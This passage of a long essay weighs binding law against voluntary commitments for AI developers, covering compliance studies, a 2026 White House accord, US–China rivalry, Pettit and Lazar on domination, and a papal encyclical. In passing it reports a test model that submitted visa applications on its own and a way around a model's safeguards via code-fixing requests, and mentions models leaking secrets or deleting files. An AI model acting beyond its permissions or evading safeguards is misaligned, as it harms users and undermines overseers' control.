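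One reason voluntary restraint may not be enough is legitimacy. People disagree about justice, and a democratic process can settle their disagreements in a way that the losing side has reason to accept. Ferretti's example is Facebook, which uses AI to decide which posts to remove. Nearly everyone wants terrorist propaganda removed, but people disagree about many other posts, and a company that decides for them could undermine free speech. With advanced AI, legitimacy matters more for contested questions, such as how much risk to accept for faster cures, than for rules that hardly anyone disputes, such as a ban on breaking into other companies' servers.

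Compliance is a better reason for a rule like that. Governments can use penalties to secure stable compliance, and can do so more safely than private groups. Policy researcher Caio Machado told CIVICUS that a pledge binds only the company that makes it and gives no independent body the power to review the company's decisions or penalize it. OpenAI changed its threshold for reporting users to the police after Tumbler Ridge, but it could do so again.

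Ferretti's remaining reason is coordination. Governments can gather information in one place and get everyone to follow the same plan, which companies in a race cannot easily do themselves. Companies that each pursue justice in their own way may interfere with one another's efforts and delay it.

Each reason depends on what the government is like. A legislature that wasn't freely elected has no special claim to settle moral disagreements, and an agency without experts may coordinate badly. Ferretti accepts this, saying that governments are the best agents "in principle (if not yet in practice)" and that companies have to take on more responsibility where the state is unfair, absent or ineffective. Even then, he thinks companies should give priority to helping governments make good laws, and rely on self-regulation only if that is impossible. By this standard, a developer that published an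 excellent safety policy while lobbying against every bill would have the wrong priorities.

### How companies have kept their promises

If voluntary promises worked well, the compliance argument would be much weaker. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

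The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it.

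A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that a company did nothing. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and several of the 16 mostly don't develop their own models. A high score is also hard to interpret, because a company might have done the same things without promising to. Wang and colleagues blame some of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments, since nobody set up a way to monitor them.

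After companies made another round of promises at a 2024 international summit in Seoul, twelve of them published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded these on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audits, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

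These grades are for documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. One could also expect a young industry to do badly by the standards of nuclear power. But the wording matters under any standard, because no one can tell whether a company has broken a vague promise. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Some companies had also weakened their frameworks over time without clear justification. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so they could all become less careful together without breaking their commitments.

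Some governments have started to give these documents legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. In the two-company game, a fine deters a company only if it is larger than what the company gains by going fast, and $1 million is tiny for a company that investors value in the trillions. Enforcing whatever companies promise also gives them a reason to promise less.

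None of this shows that binding rules would do better. Wang and colleagues note that there is still little evidence for comparing voluntary and mandatory approaches to AI. Like Stelling and colleagues, they found large gaps in what companies have promised and in what outsiders can check. A badly written law could leave the same gaps.

### The White House Accord

On September 16, 2026, a coalition of five individuals and 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to US Senate leaders. They wanted any AI law to let the government, rather than the companies, set enforceable safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They acknowledged that developers had made progress on voluntary transparency, but argued that companies would still decide how much to disclose.

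Thirteen days later President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. Microsoft was not among them. The one-page agreement provides for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company is to have internal controls, people to monitor them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

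The coalition and the signatories agreed that outsiders should check developers' work. They differed over who should be in charge:

| | Coalition's request | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standards | The government | Each company |
| Outside audits | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| If a company falls short | The government can enforce the standard | No legal penalty |
| Who has to comply | Developers of advanced AI | The six companies that signed |

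Trump called the Accord "morally binding". A promise creates a moral duty, but this one gives no official the power to act when a company breaks its word. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies had already been taking some of the steps or had already promised them. The signatories themselves wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Amodei called the agreement only "a start".

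Trump has since put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). On October 15 it adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. It has also commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

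The Accord had no deadlines until December 3. Each of the six companies has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

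If developers are in an assurance game, good audits might be all they need, and the Accord could be more useful than its critics expect. This depends on what the auditors can check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that if reviewers grade a company's commitments as written, the result may be very open to interpretation. Reviewers could instead translate the commitments into specific controls and test those, as auditors do in finance. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, each company would still gain by going fast, even if a perfect audit showed that its rivals were being careful. Amodei has since written that only a legal mandate can ensure that every developer complies.

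### Can competition make AI safer?

Some people think competition makes companies more careful, contrary to the race argument. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". A company whose models leak secrets or delete files will lose customers to one whose models don't. In the two-company game, this loss of customers would have the same effect as a fine if it took more than 1 point from the careless company.

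There is some evidence that competition can encourage companies to keep voluntary commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete fiercely, and they averaged 74% on the White House commitments. The other ten companies averaged 41%. But the members are also richer and better known, they were among the first to sign, and the forum publishes guidance on how to meet such commitments. Their higher scores could be due to cooperation as much as to competition.

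The frameworks written after Seoul are less encouraging. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 54% by copying the best peer's practice on each criterion, but none scored above 34%. If customers strongly rewarded good safety frameworks, more companies would probably have copied one another by now.

Competition is best at correcting faults that customers notice and suffer from. It does much less to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face. Customers choosing a chatbot also cannot tell which company is more likely to lose control of a future system, and switching after a catastrophe would be too late.

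### Can the law keep up?

Law is certainly slow. VandeHei and Allen observed on December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay called for oversight, that there were no new laws and no real enforcement, while the models had kept improving. Anthropic could delay a training run without waiting for Congress. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and follow the same approach in countries with different legal systems. A law passed too early might lock in a poor method.

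Ferretti concedes that companies have to regulate themselves until the law catches up. That is a reason for them to be careful now, but it does not count against passing a law. A legislature can also write the general duty into a statute and leave the technical details to an agency that can revise them more quickly. The EU's AI Act does something similar. It places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show compliance by signing a more detailed code of practice.

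Official rules can be as easy to change as voluntary promises. The 2023 commitments formally outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which the government later rescinded. A statute is usually harder to repeal than an order, which makes a good statute more dependable but also increases the harm a bad one can do.

### Rivalry with China

The most influential argument against binding rules in the United States is probably that the country would lose its lead in AI to China. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Newsday). In September he described AI as a race between the two countries with no second place.

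The two-company game shows why this is a serious argument. If the players are instead the United States and China, and one country makes its developers careful while the other races, the careful country gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Juvshik, who supports regulation, accepts that other countries could take advantage of American restraint in this way.

But the argument applies only to rules that slow a country down. A requirement to report accidents would hardly affect the race. A law that made developers protect their model weights would help the United States keep its lead, because American models would be harder for anyone in China to copy. Most of the companies scored zero on their commitment to protect model weights.

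When a rule does cause delay, how much the delay matters depends largely on the size of the lead. Trump has also said that the United States is "leading by a lot". If so, it can be more cautious than a country with a rival close behind, just as the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can be safer when it is further ahead. An American law would also apply to all American developers. Each would still have to worry about Chinese companies, but it would no longer lose ground to its American rivals by obeying the law.

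The argument also depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. In the model, a leader whose capability is public chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, which is how bad it thinks losing would be relative to a disaster. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses 0.2 if it thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster, but 0.4 if it thinks losing would be half as bad. Someone can dread living in a world that China dominates and still think it much better than everyone dying. The closer the feared disaster is to extinction, the harder it is to justify taking a greater risk of it to win.

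Acting alone is still dangerous. A government might be right not to pass a rule if its lead is small, the rule would cause a long delay, and its rival is more reckless.

A treaty is different because it would bind both countries, and the danger the argument describes comes from one country being careful while the other is not. Chinese officials could use the same reasoning to reject rules of their own. If both governments followed it, both countries would race, and each would get a payoff of 1 instead of a possible 3. The argument that companies need a common law to stop them racing therefore also supports a common treaty for countries.

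Treaties lack the penalties that make a national law effective, since no world government can fine the United States or China. Juvshik gives the example of the Paris Agreement on climate change, which the United Nations cannot enforce. The philosopher Luciano Floridi warns that non-binding agreements dominate international AI governance, and he thinks their growing number creates a "crying wolf" effect that makes them less credible. Countries could punish one another with trade restrictions, but these would also hurt the country that imposed them.

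If the countries are in an assurance game, where each prefers to be careful as long as the other is, an AI treaty could work even without penalties. A government that believes an uncontrolled AI would harm its own people has this preference, and inspectors might give it enough confidence that its rival is being careful. A government that cares mainly about military advantage will be tempted to cheat. Inspection is also difficult, because training a model is easier to hide than building a missile silo and each country would worry that inspectors were stealing its secrets.

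The United States and China took a small first step in September, when they agreed during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump said afterwards that he had not wanted to do more, because the United States was ahead. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has since endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

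A government that fears being the only one to restrict AI can legislate without waiting for a treaty. It could introduce security and reporting rules immediately, and pass stricter limits that take effect only when its main rivals adopt similar ones. If the United States did this, it would not lose its lead by going first, and its rivals could no longer use the speed of American development as a reason to refuse limits.

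## Power that does not answer to the public

Even if every developer were careful and AI never caused a catastrophe, a few companies would still decide what the world's most widely used AI systems refuse to do, which information they present first, and how much risk everyone else has to live with. Some people think this is reason enough to regulate, however safe the models are. They argue that anyone with power over matters that shape everyone's life must answer to the people affected. Developers answer mainly to their owners, so public law has to make them answer to everyone else. The pope has raised a similar worry in an encyclical that warns of a morality set by a few.

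### The kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave this argument its best-known form in *Republicanism* (1997). He considers a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him do as he likes. Pettit thinks this slave is plainly not free, and that freedom must therefore mean more than a lack of interference. The master could interfere tomorrow for any reason or none, and the slave could do nothing about it. The slave therefore has good reason to flatter his master and watch his moods.

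Pettit calls this condition domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere at will in choices the other is in a position to make, whether or not it ever does. Someone can also interfere without dominating. If you give a friend the key to your liquor cabinet and tell her to return it only at a day's notice, she interferes when she refuses to give it back tonight, but she does so on your terms. Pettit thinks good laws work similarly. A tax inspector takes your money, but if citizens share control of the tax law as equals, the inspector does not dominate you.

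A well-meaning developer can be in the kindly master's position. A hospital might run its appointments and records on one company's model. Even if the company has always treated the hospital well, the contract might let it change the model, raise the price or close the account at any time. The hospital's managers might then hesitate to criticize the company publicly. A new owner might also treat the hospital less well. The philosopher Seth Lazar points out in *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) that Twitter's change of leadership in 2022 showed how easily the intentions behind a platform can change with its owner.

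On Pettit's view, the hospital has a complaint before anything goes wrong, so the argument applies to good companies as well as bad ones. A law that required notice, reasons and a right of appeal would remove much of the complaint, even if the company never behaved differently.

The hospital has less to complain about if it can easily change suppliers. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider an assistant that refuses to buy meat because of the values its developer gave it. They think it does not coerce people who can use another assistant or buy the meat themselves, just as a vegan supermarket does not coerce shoppers. That would change if the assistant became the only practical way to shop. Competition can therefore give customers some protection, although a hospital might need years to move its records.

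The charge of domination is strongest where developers endanger outsiders such as Hugging Face, because outsiders cannot protect themselves by changing suppliers. Breaking up the largest developers might increase that danger, since adding rivals often reduced safety in Armstrong and his colleagues' model of an AI race.

Critics also think Pettit's standard for freedom is too demanding. Your neighbors could always band together and rob you, so if the mere possibility of interference took away your freedom, nobody would ever be free. Lazar rejects Pettit's idea of freedom in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022), partly because he thinks we can never completely rule out domination. For him, freedom depends on the risk of wrongful interference, which may be low for a slave whose master is kind. But the slave is still not the master's equal, and Lazar thinks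 such inequality is objectionable in itself. Someone can therefore reject Pettit's account of freedom and still object to the developer's power.

### Good ends, proper procedure and proper authority

In Lazar's account, someone has power over you if they can significantly affect your life and you cannot do the same to them. How much that power matters depends on how strongly it affects each person, how much of their life it reaches and how many people are subject to it. Small effects on many people can add up. If 100 million voters were evenly split between two parties and an AI assistant persuaded one in every 500 supporters of one party to switch to the other, the other party would win by 200,000 votes.

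Lazar does not think power is always bad, since it can protect the weak from the strong. But he thinks people who hold it have to meet three standards, which he calls "what", "how" and "who":

- **Good ends (what).** They use the power for purposes that justify it.
- **Proper procedure (how).** They stay within limits and follow rules that people can know in advance. They treat like cases alike, and people can challenge their decisions and remove them for misconduct.
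- **Proper authority (who).** They have the right to make the decision. When the power amounts to governing, Lazar thinks this right has to come from the governed through a democratic process.

Meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting the others. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments wanted phone apps to help trace the contacts of infected people. The apps worked well only with a Bluetooth system that Apple and Google had developed, and the two companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not add to the authorities' own contact tracing. Lazar sets aside whether they struck the right balance. He objects that two companies made the choice for everyone, when it belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

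A developer deciding how much risk to take with a new model is in much the same position. It may choose well, perhaps better than a legislature would, but Lazar argues that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, just because he is a dictator. He accepts that a sufficiently good end can justify unauthorized power when no less objectionable means would achieve it. The duty to make developers answer to the public can therefore be overridden. For example, a developer that had to shut down a rogue model within minutes would not need to wait for permission.

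Lazar argues that the standards become stricter as the stakes rise, and that they matter most when a company governs, meaning that it sets and enforces the rules by which some institution works. This is a reply to the common objection that a company may design its own products as it likes. A recipe app hardly needs a public mandate, but a model that hundreds of millions of people use to write, search and work probably does. The line between the two is vague, and a law would have to draw it somewhere.

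### Why clicking "accept" is not enough

Lazar has two main objections to the argument, which a developer might make, that users gave it authority when they accepted its terms and conditions. First, a user's agreement affects other people. The data a user shares can help a company draw conclusions about people who never agreed to anything, and the user has no right to agree for them. Second, consent counts only if the user had a reasonable alternative, and giving up digital services altogether is too great a sacrifice to be one. The second objection is weaker if several developers offer quite different terms, but the first still applies.

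People also need to be able to find out what they have authorized. Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret lottery to appoint 100 litter constables and keeps no record of who won. When one of them tells you to pick up litter, you cannot know whether he has any authority, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any. Lazar concludes that anyone who uses AI to govern must be able to explain to the political community how they make their decisions.

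Some of what developers know would help hackers if it became public. Lazar considers a similar problem with military secrets, and suggests that the armed forces explain their use of AI to elected representatives in a secure setting. Developers could share details of their security in the same way.

The case for imposing these duties by law is that a check a company cannot remove has to come from outside, usually from the law. If a company sets up an ethics board with the power to overrule its managers, but the managers can dissolve the board, it restrains them only for as long as they want it to, and they remain in the position of the kindly master. Fairly light rules that made developers explain important decisions, give notice of changes and hear appeals would deal with much of the complaint without limiting what they may build.

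### What the public wants

If authority comes from the public, what the public wants matters. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, which cites the poll, describes President Trump's June 2026 executive order as the first sign that he was listening to Americans' anxieties about AI.

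The question made people choose between rules and speed, so the result is more informative than if it had only asked whether AI needs rules. But it does not show which rules people want, since someone who wants developers to report accidents and someone who wants to ban superintelligence could give the same answer. Gallup also asked the question before the model withdrawals and the Hugging Face breach of 2026, which may have changed people's minds in either direction.

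Steingrüber and Baum discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, a mathematical argument that majorities tend to be right when people choose between two options, one of which is correct. If each of 1,001 people has a 51% chance of being right and they judge independently, the majority has a 74% chance of being right. With 10,001 people, the chance rises to 98%. But if each person has only a 49% chance, the majority's chance falls to 26% with 1,001 people and 2% with 10,001. People who have read the same headlines also do not judge independently, as the theorem requires. A panel of experts could appeal to the theorem too, so it does not show that the public should decide.

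Majority support suggests that a law on AI would not impose a small group's wishes on everyone else, and it makes it hard for developers to claim that the public approves of their working without rules. An elected government also has some reason to do what most voters want. But majorities have supported unjust laws, so their support cannot by itself establish a moral duty. An American poll also leaves out people abroad who use the same models and face the same dangers.

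A poll also does not authorize anyone to do anything. Lazar argues that people must confer power publicly and be able to take it back, as they can through elections. Steingrüber and Baum add that democratic procedures themselves rest on moral assumptions, such as the equality of votes, that some people might reject. Defenders of democracy have to argue for those assumptions rather than try to settle them with another vote.

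### When the government has the power

Pettit worries about domination by the state, which has police and prisons, as well as by private parties. Governments can also misuse AI. Lazar describes Australia's "Robodebt" system, which automatically sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. It wrongly applied an averaging rule to estimate their income, and its mistakes fell disproportionately on the people least able to bear them.

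In June 2026 the US government showed how much power it already had over developers. On June 2, Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that set out a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026).

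Ten days later, on a Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter relied on export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, but it also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

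Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which mostly involved asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all new frontier models. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but it had received only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little they could use to check either account.

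The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI began with around 20 partners on June 26. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9,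 after more government testing.

### Licensing without a statute

Critics with quite different politics said this amounted to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and says that nobody knew its requirements, apparently including the administration. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called the framework "voluntary" in name only. The government had still not published it by mid-October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

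The White House rejected the charge. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said of OpenAI's release that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to launch. This may be formally true of OpenAI, which described its cooperation as voluntary, but it is harder to say of Anthropic, which received a legal order. A request also carries more weight from a government that has just forced a rival's products off the market. Like the slave of a kindly master, OpenAI had reason to please the government even if no official threatened it.

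The framework leaves officials a great deal of discretion. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models the framework covers. The government then gets access to a covered model for 30 days before the developer shares it with "trusted partners". The order doesn't define that term or set a date by which anyone else must get access. The article warns that officials and a few favored companies could keep a model to themselves indefinitely. It also notes that an openly mandatory system would have needed a basis in statute, and that courts would have stopped one without it.

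Lazar's standards help to show what was wrong with the June directive, even if the danger was real:

| | A developer decides alone | The June directive | A statute with published standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good ends** | Depends on the developer | Possibly, since the models were skilled at hacking | Depends on the standards |
| **Proper procedure** | No outside rules or right of appeal | No published standard or detailed reasons | Yes, if people can challenge decisions in court |
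| **Proper authority** | None from the public | Partial, since voters elected the president but Congress had not approved AI licensing | Yes, at least over the country's own citizens |

### Sanctions and protected speech

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes requiring official approval for AI models, but *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the informal system is worse than a formal one. An agency acting under a statute would have to publish its reasons, allow criticism and appeals, and stay within the powers Congress gave it. Under the informal system, a government that wants to punish a developer needs only an existing legal tool, such as export controls. Anthropic had to negotiate in private to have such controls lifted.

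Londoño concludes that companies that refuse the "voluntary" tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is better evidence that officials were unpredictable than that they punished a refusal, because Anthropic says it had worked with the government on testing for weeks before the launch. A separate dispute better supports the charge of retaliation. The Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that can shut a company out of defense work, during an argument over how the military may use AI. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, call the government's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

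In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published in October, Londoño (2026) connects this power to free speech. People use AI to write, argue and learn, so a government that can punish developers at will could pressure them over their models' output. He thinks limits on the government are as urgent as limits on the companies. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, the lawyer Preston Byrne (2026) goes further. He sees the strictest proposals as government control over speech and publication, and says there is no evidence either that AI will destroy humanity or that total state control is the right response.

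American courts have long distrusted officials who can grant or refuse permission to speak. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the US Supreme Court struck down a local law that let a mayor decide, without clear standards, which newspapers could put their vending boxes on city property. The newspaper did not have to show that the mayor had treated it unfairly, because the court reasoned that such a power could make publishers censor themselves even if the mayor never abused it. Pettit likewise argues that a slave will watch his master's moods even if the master never mistreats him.

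It is less clear that AI models themselves count as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licensing of encryption code violated the First Amendment, but the court withdrew the ruling when it agreed to rehear the case. Programmers can read such code, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

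The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of the documents in which developers set out their models' values runs into the First Amendment. A law dictating how models answer questions about abortion would be close to censorship, but a law requiring developers to protect their weights from theft would not restrict anyone's opinions. Rules that force companies to publish safety plans do compel speech, but many industries already have to disclose facts about their products.

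### Would published rules be better?

Defenders of regulation can reply that the events of June are an argument against official discretion and for law. Pettit similarly proposes to counter domination by the state with laws that people know in advance, powers divided among several bodies, and ways for citizens to contest decisions. For AI, this would mean published safety standards, written reasons for blocking a model, appeals to a court, and an agency that the president cannot direct case by case.

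Some of the government's critics reached a similar conclusion. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law with clear standards that cover only significant risks and firmly limit regulators. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, treats the withdrawal as evidence that the country needs a more stable system. Even while protesting, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

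The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that rejecting an AI law would keep the government out of AI. In June, the government forced two models off the market even though Congress had not passed a licensing law. Courts can also restrain officials. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that a federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the supply chain dispute. A preliminary injunction gives temporary protection while a case continues, so it does not settle who was right.

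But a new law could make matters worse. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls and supply chain labels, a hostile administration would keep those powers and gain another. An agency is hardly independent if the president can dismiss its head for an unwelcome decision. Courts may also be too slow to stop an abuse while it is happening, since the controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days.

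Careful drafting could deal with some of these problems. A law might let officials block a dangerous model immediately, but have the block expire after two weeks unless a judge extended it. The judge could examine secret evidence in private. The government could then respond to an emergency, but could not keep a model off the market indefinitely without giving a judge its reasons.

Such a law would be hard to pass. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that members of the new Congress want strict AI regulation, but that any bill has to survive a veto from President Trump, who prefers light regulation. Without two-thirds of both houses to override him, they would need him to sign a law that limited his own discretion.

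The reply also depends on fair elections and on courts that can rule against the government. Where rulers control both, a statute would give them more power over developers without making that power accountable to anyone. People there may still need protection from dangerous AI, but they would have little reason to prefer domination by the state to domination by a company.

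## Human dignity and the common good

Pettit and Lazar ask who holds power and on what terms, while Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of thought on economic and political life, starts with what power is for. Pope Leo XIV applied this teaching to AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), his first encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching. He signed it on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII had defended industrial workers and told governments to protect them. *Magnifica Humanitas* came out on May 25 and has roughly 42,000 words, by the count in Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Professors Clooney, Zegarra Reflect on Pope Leo's AI Encyclical* (2026).

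### From dignity to law

Leo holds in paragraphs 50 to 53 that dignity belongs to everyone and that nobody has to earn it. AI makes it more dangerous to believe that people's value depends on what they can do, because a machine that does it better would then make them less valuable. On Leo's view, a translator who loses her job to software has the same dignity as before.

The common good means the shared social conditions that let people and groups flourish, such as clean air and honest courts. The Church has long held that governments must help secure these conditions because families cannot do so alone. Leo makes the state responsible for them in paragraphs 59 to 63, which covers the step of the five-step argument that places the duty on the state. This doesn't yet favor regulation, because a government that cares about the common good must also consider the cures that a rule might delay.

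Paragraphs 65 to 67 concern the universal destination of goods, the Catholic belief that God intends the goods of the earth for everyone. People may own property, but they have obligations to those who go without. Leo extends this principle from land and factories to algorithms and data. A developer could still own its model, but would need a good reason for keeping most of humanity from the benefits.

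Leo denies in paragraph 104 that AI is morally neutral. A system that ranks job applicants, for example, already reflects someone's decision about what makes a good employee, whatever the employer does with the ranking. In this respect it differs from a knife, which can cut bread or kill and to which people often compare AI. Leo also writes that using AI is "never a purely technical matter" when it affects people's lives, a line that Field (2026) quotes in *The Pope isn’t AGI-pilled*.

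He concludes in paragraph 106 that ethics in the abstract is not enough without law and independent oversight. He therefore disagrees with people who would leave the matter to company codes of conduct. His conclusion fits the companies' patchy record on their White House commitments.

In paragraph 107, Leo goes beyond most technical work on safety by arguing that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people choose the values. Suppose 30 of a developer's employees write principles that its model follows perfectly. Hundreds of millions of people would then rely on a system whose values they had no part in choosing, which Pettit would call a form of domination. Better engineering cannot solve that problem, and might make it worse, because a model that obeys perfectly gives more power to whoever controls it.

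Leo adds in paragraph 110 that regulation is not enough and that AI must be "disarmed". He also calls for "freeing technology from monopolistic control" and for a shared framework to curb a technological arms race. By disarming AI he probably means that companies and governments should stop using it as a weapon in their contests for profit and power, not that they should dismantle it. A statute can limit how they compete but cannot change their desire to win. This is consistent with his call for law in paragraph 106, since law can be necessary without being sufficient.

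### What a secular reader can accept

Leo's ultimate reason for human dignity is religious. As Su (2026), in *The Pope’s Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, puts it, he repeats the Church's ancient answer that God created people in his own image. A reader who does not believe in God cannot accept that reason, but may have other reasons for the same conclusions:

| Conclusion | Religious reason | Possible secular reason |
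|---|---|---|
| Everyone has equal dignity | God created each person in his image | Each person can reason and choose their own ends |
| The state must serve the common good | Political authority has a place in God's plan | People need some conditions that they cannot secure alone |
| Everyone should share in the benefits of AI | God intends the earth's goods for all | Millions of people wrote the text that developers use to train models |
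| Developers need independent oversight | None needed | Nobody should be the only judge of their own conduct |

The best-known secular account of dignity comes from Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. An employer may use a worker's labor, because the worker can agree to the arrangement for her own reasons. Someone who borrows money with a false promise to repay it uses the lender merely as a means, since the lender cannot agree to a plan that depends on deceiving him. A company that designs a chatbot to pass for a human friend, so that lonely customers keep paying, treats them in much the same way. Kant also held that a person has dignity rather than a price, since anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent.

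Kant bases dignity on the capacity to reason and to act on moral principles, so his followers, unlike the Church, have to explain why infants and people in comas have it too. Kant's view could in principle extend dignity to a machine that reasoned and chose its own ends, while Leo rejects personhood for AI, partly because it has no body and does not grow through experience. This disagreement hardly affects most rules on AI, which protect workers, users and bystanders who have dignity on both views, but it would matter a great deal if developers one day claimed rights for their models.

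The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept in medical ethics because it means no more than respect for persons and their autonomy. She has a point, since a lawmaker can object to a chatbot deceiving its users without mentioning dignity, and people appeal to dignity on both sides of questions such as assisted dying. But dignity rules out the argument that society can disregard people whose work has lost its market value. Autonomy alone doesn't obviously rule that out, since a person can be free to choose and still have nothing to offer that anyone will pay for.

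A legislature in a country with many religions also needs reasons that most citizens can share. Rawls thought that people could bring religious arguments into politics as long as they eventually gave such reasons too. Leo's argument for independent oversight seems to meet this standard. His extension of the universal destination of goods to algorithms is harder to express in terms most citizens share. The public has some claim because it contributed to the training data, but developers can reply that they paid for the computers and that copying a text does not take it away from its writer. Patent law offers a model for a compromise, since it lets inventors profit from an invention for about 20 years before anyone may use it.

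### Subsidiarity for and against the state

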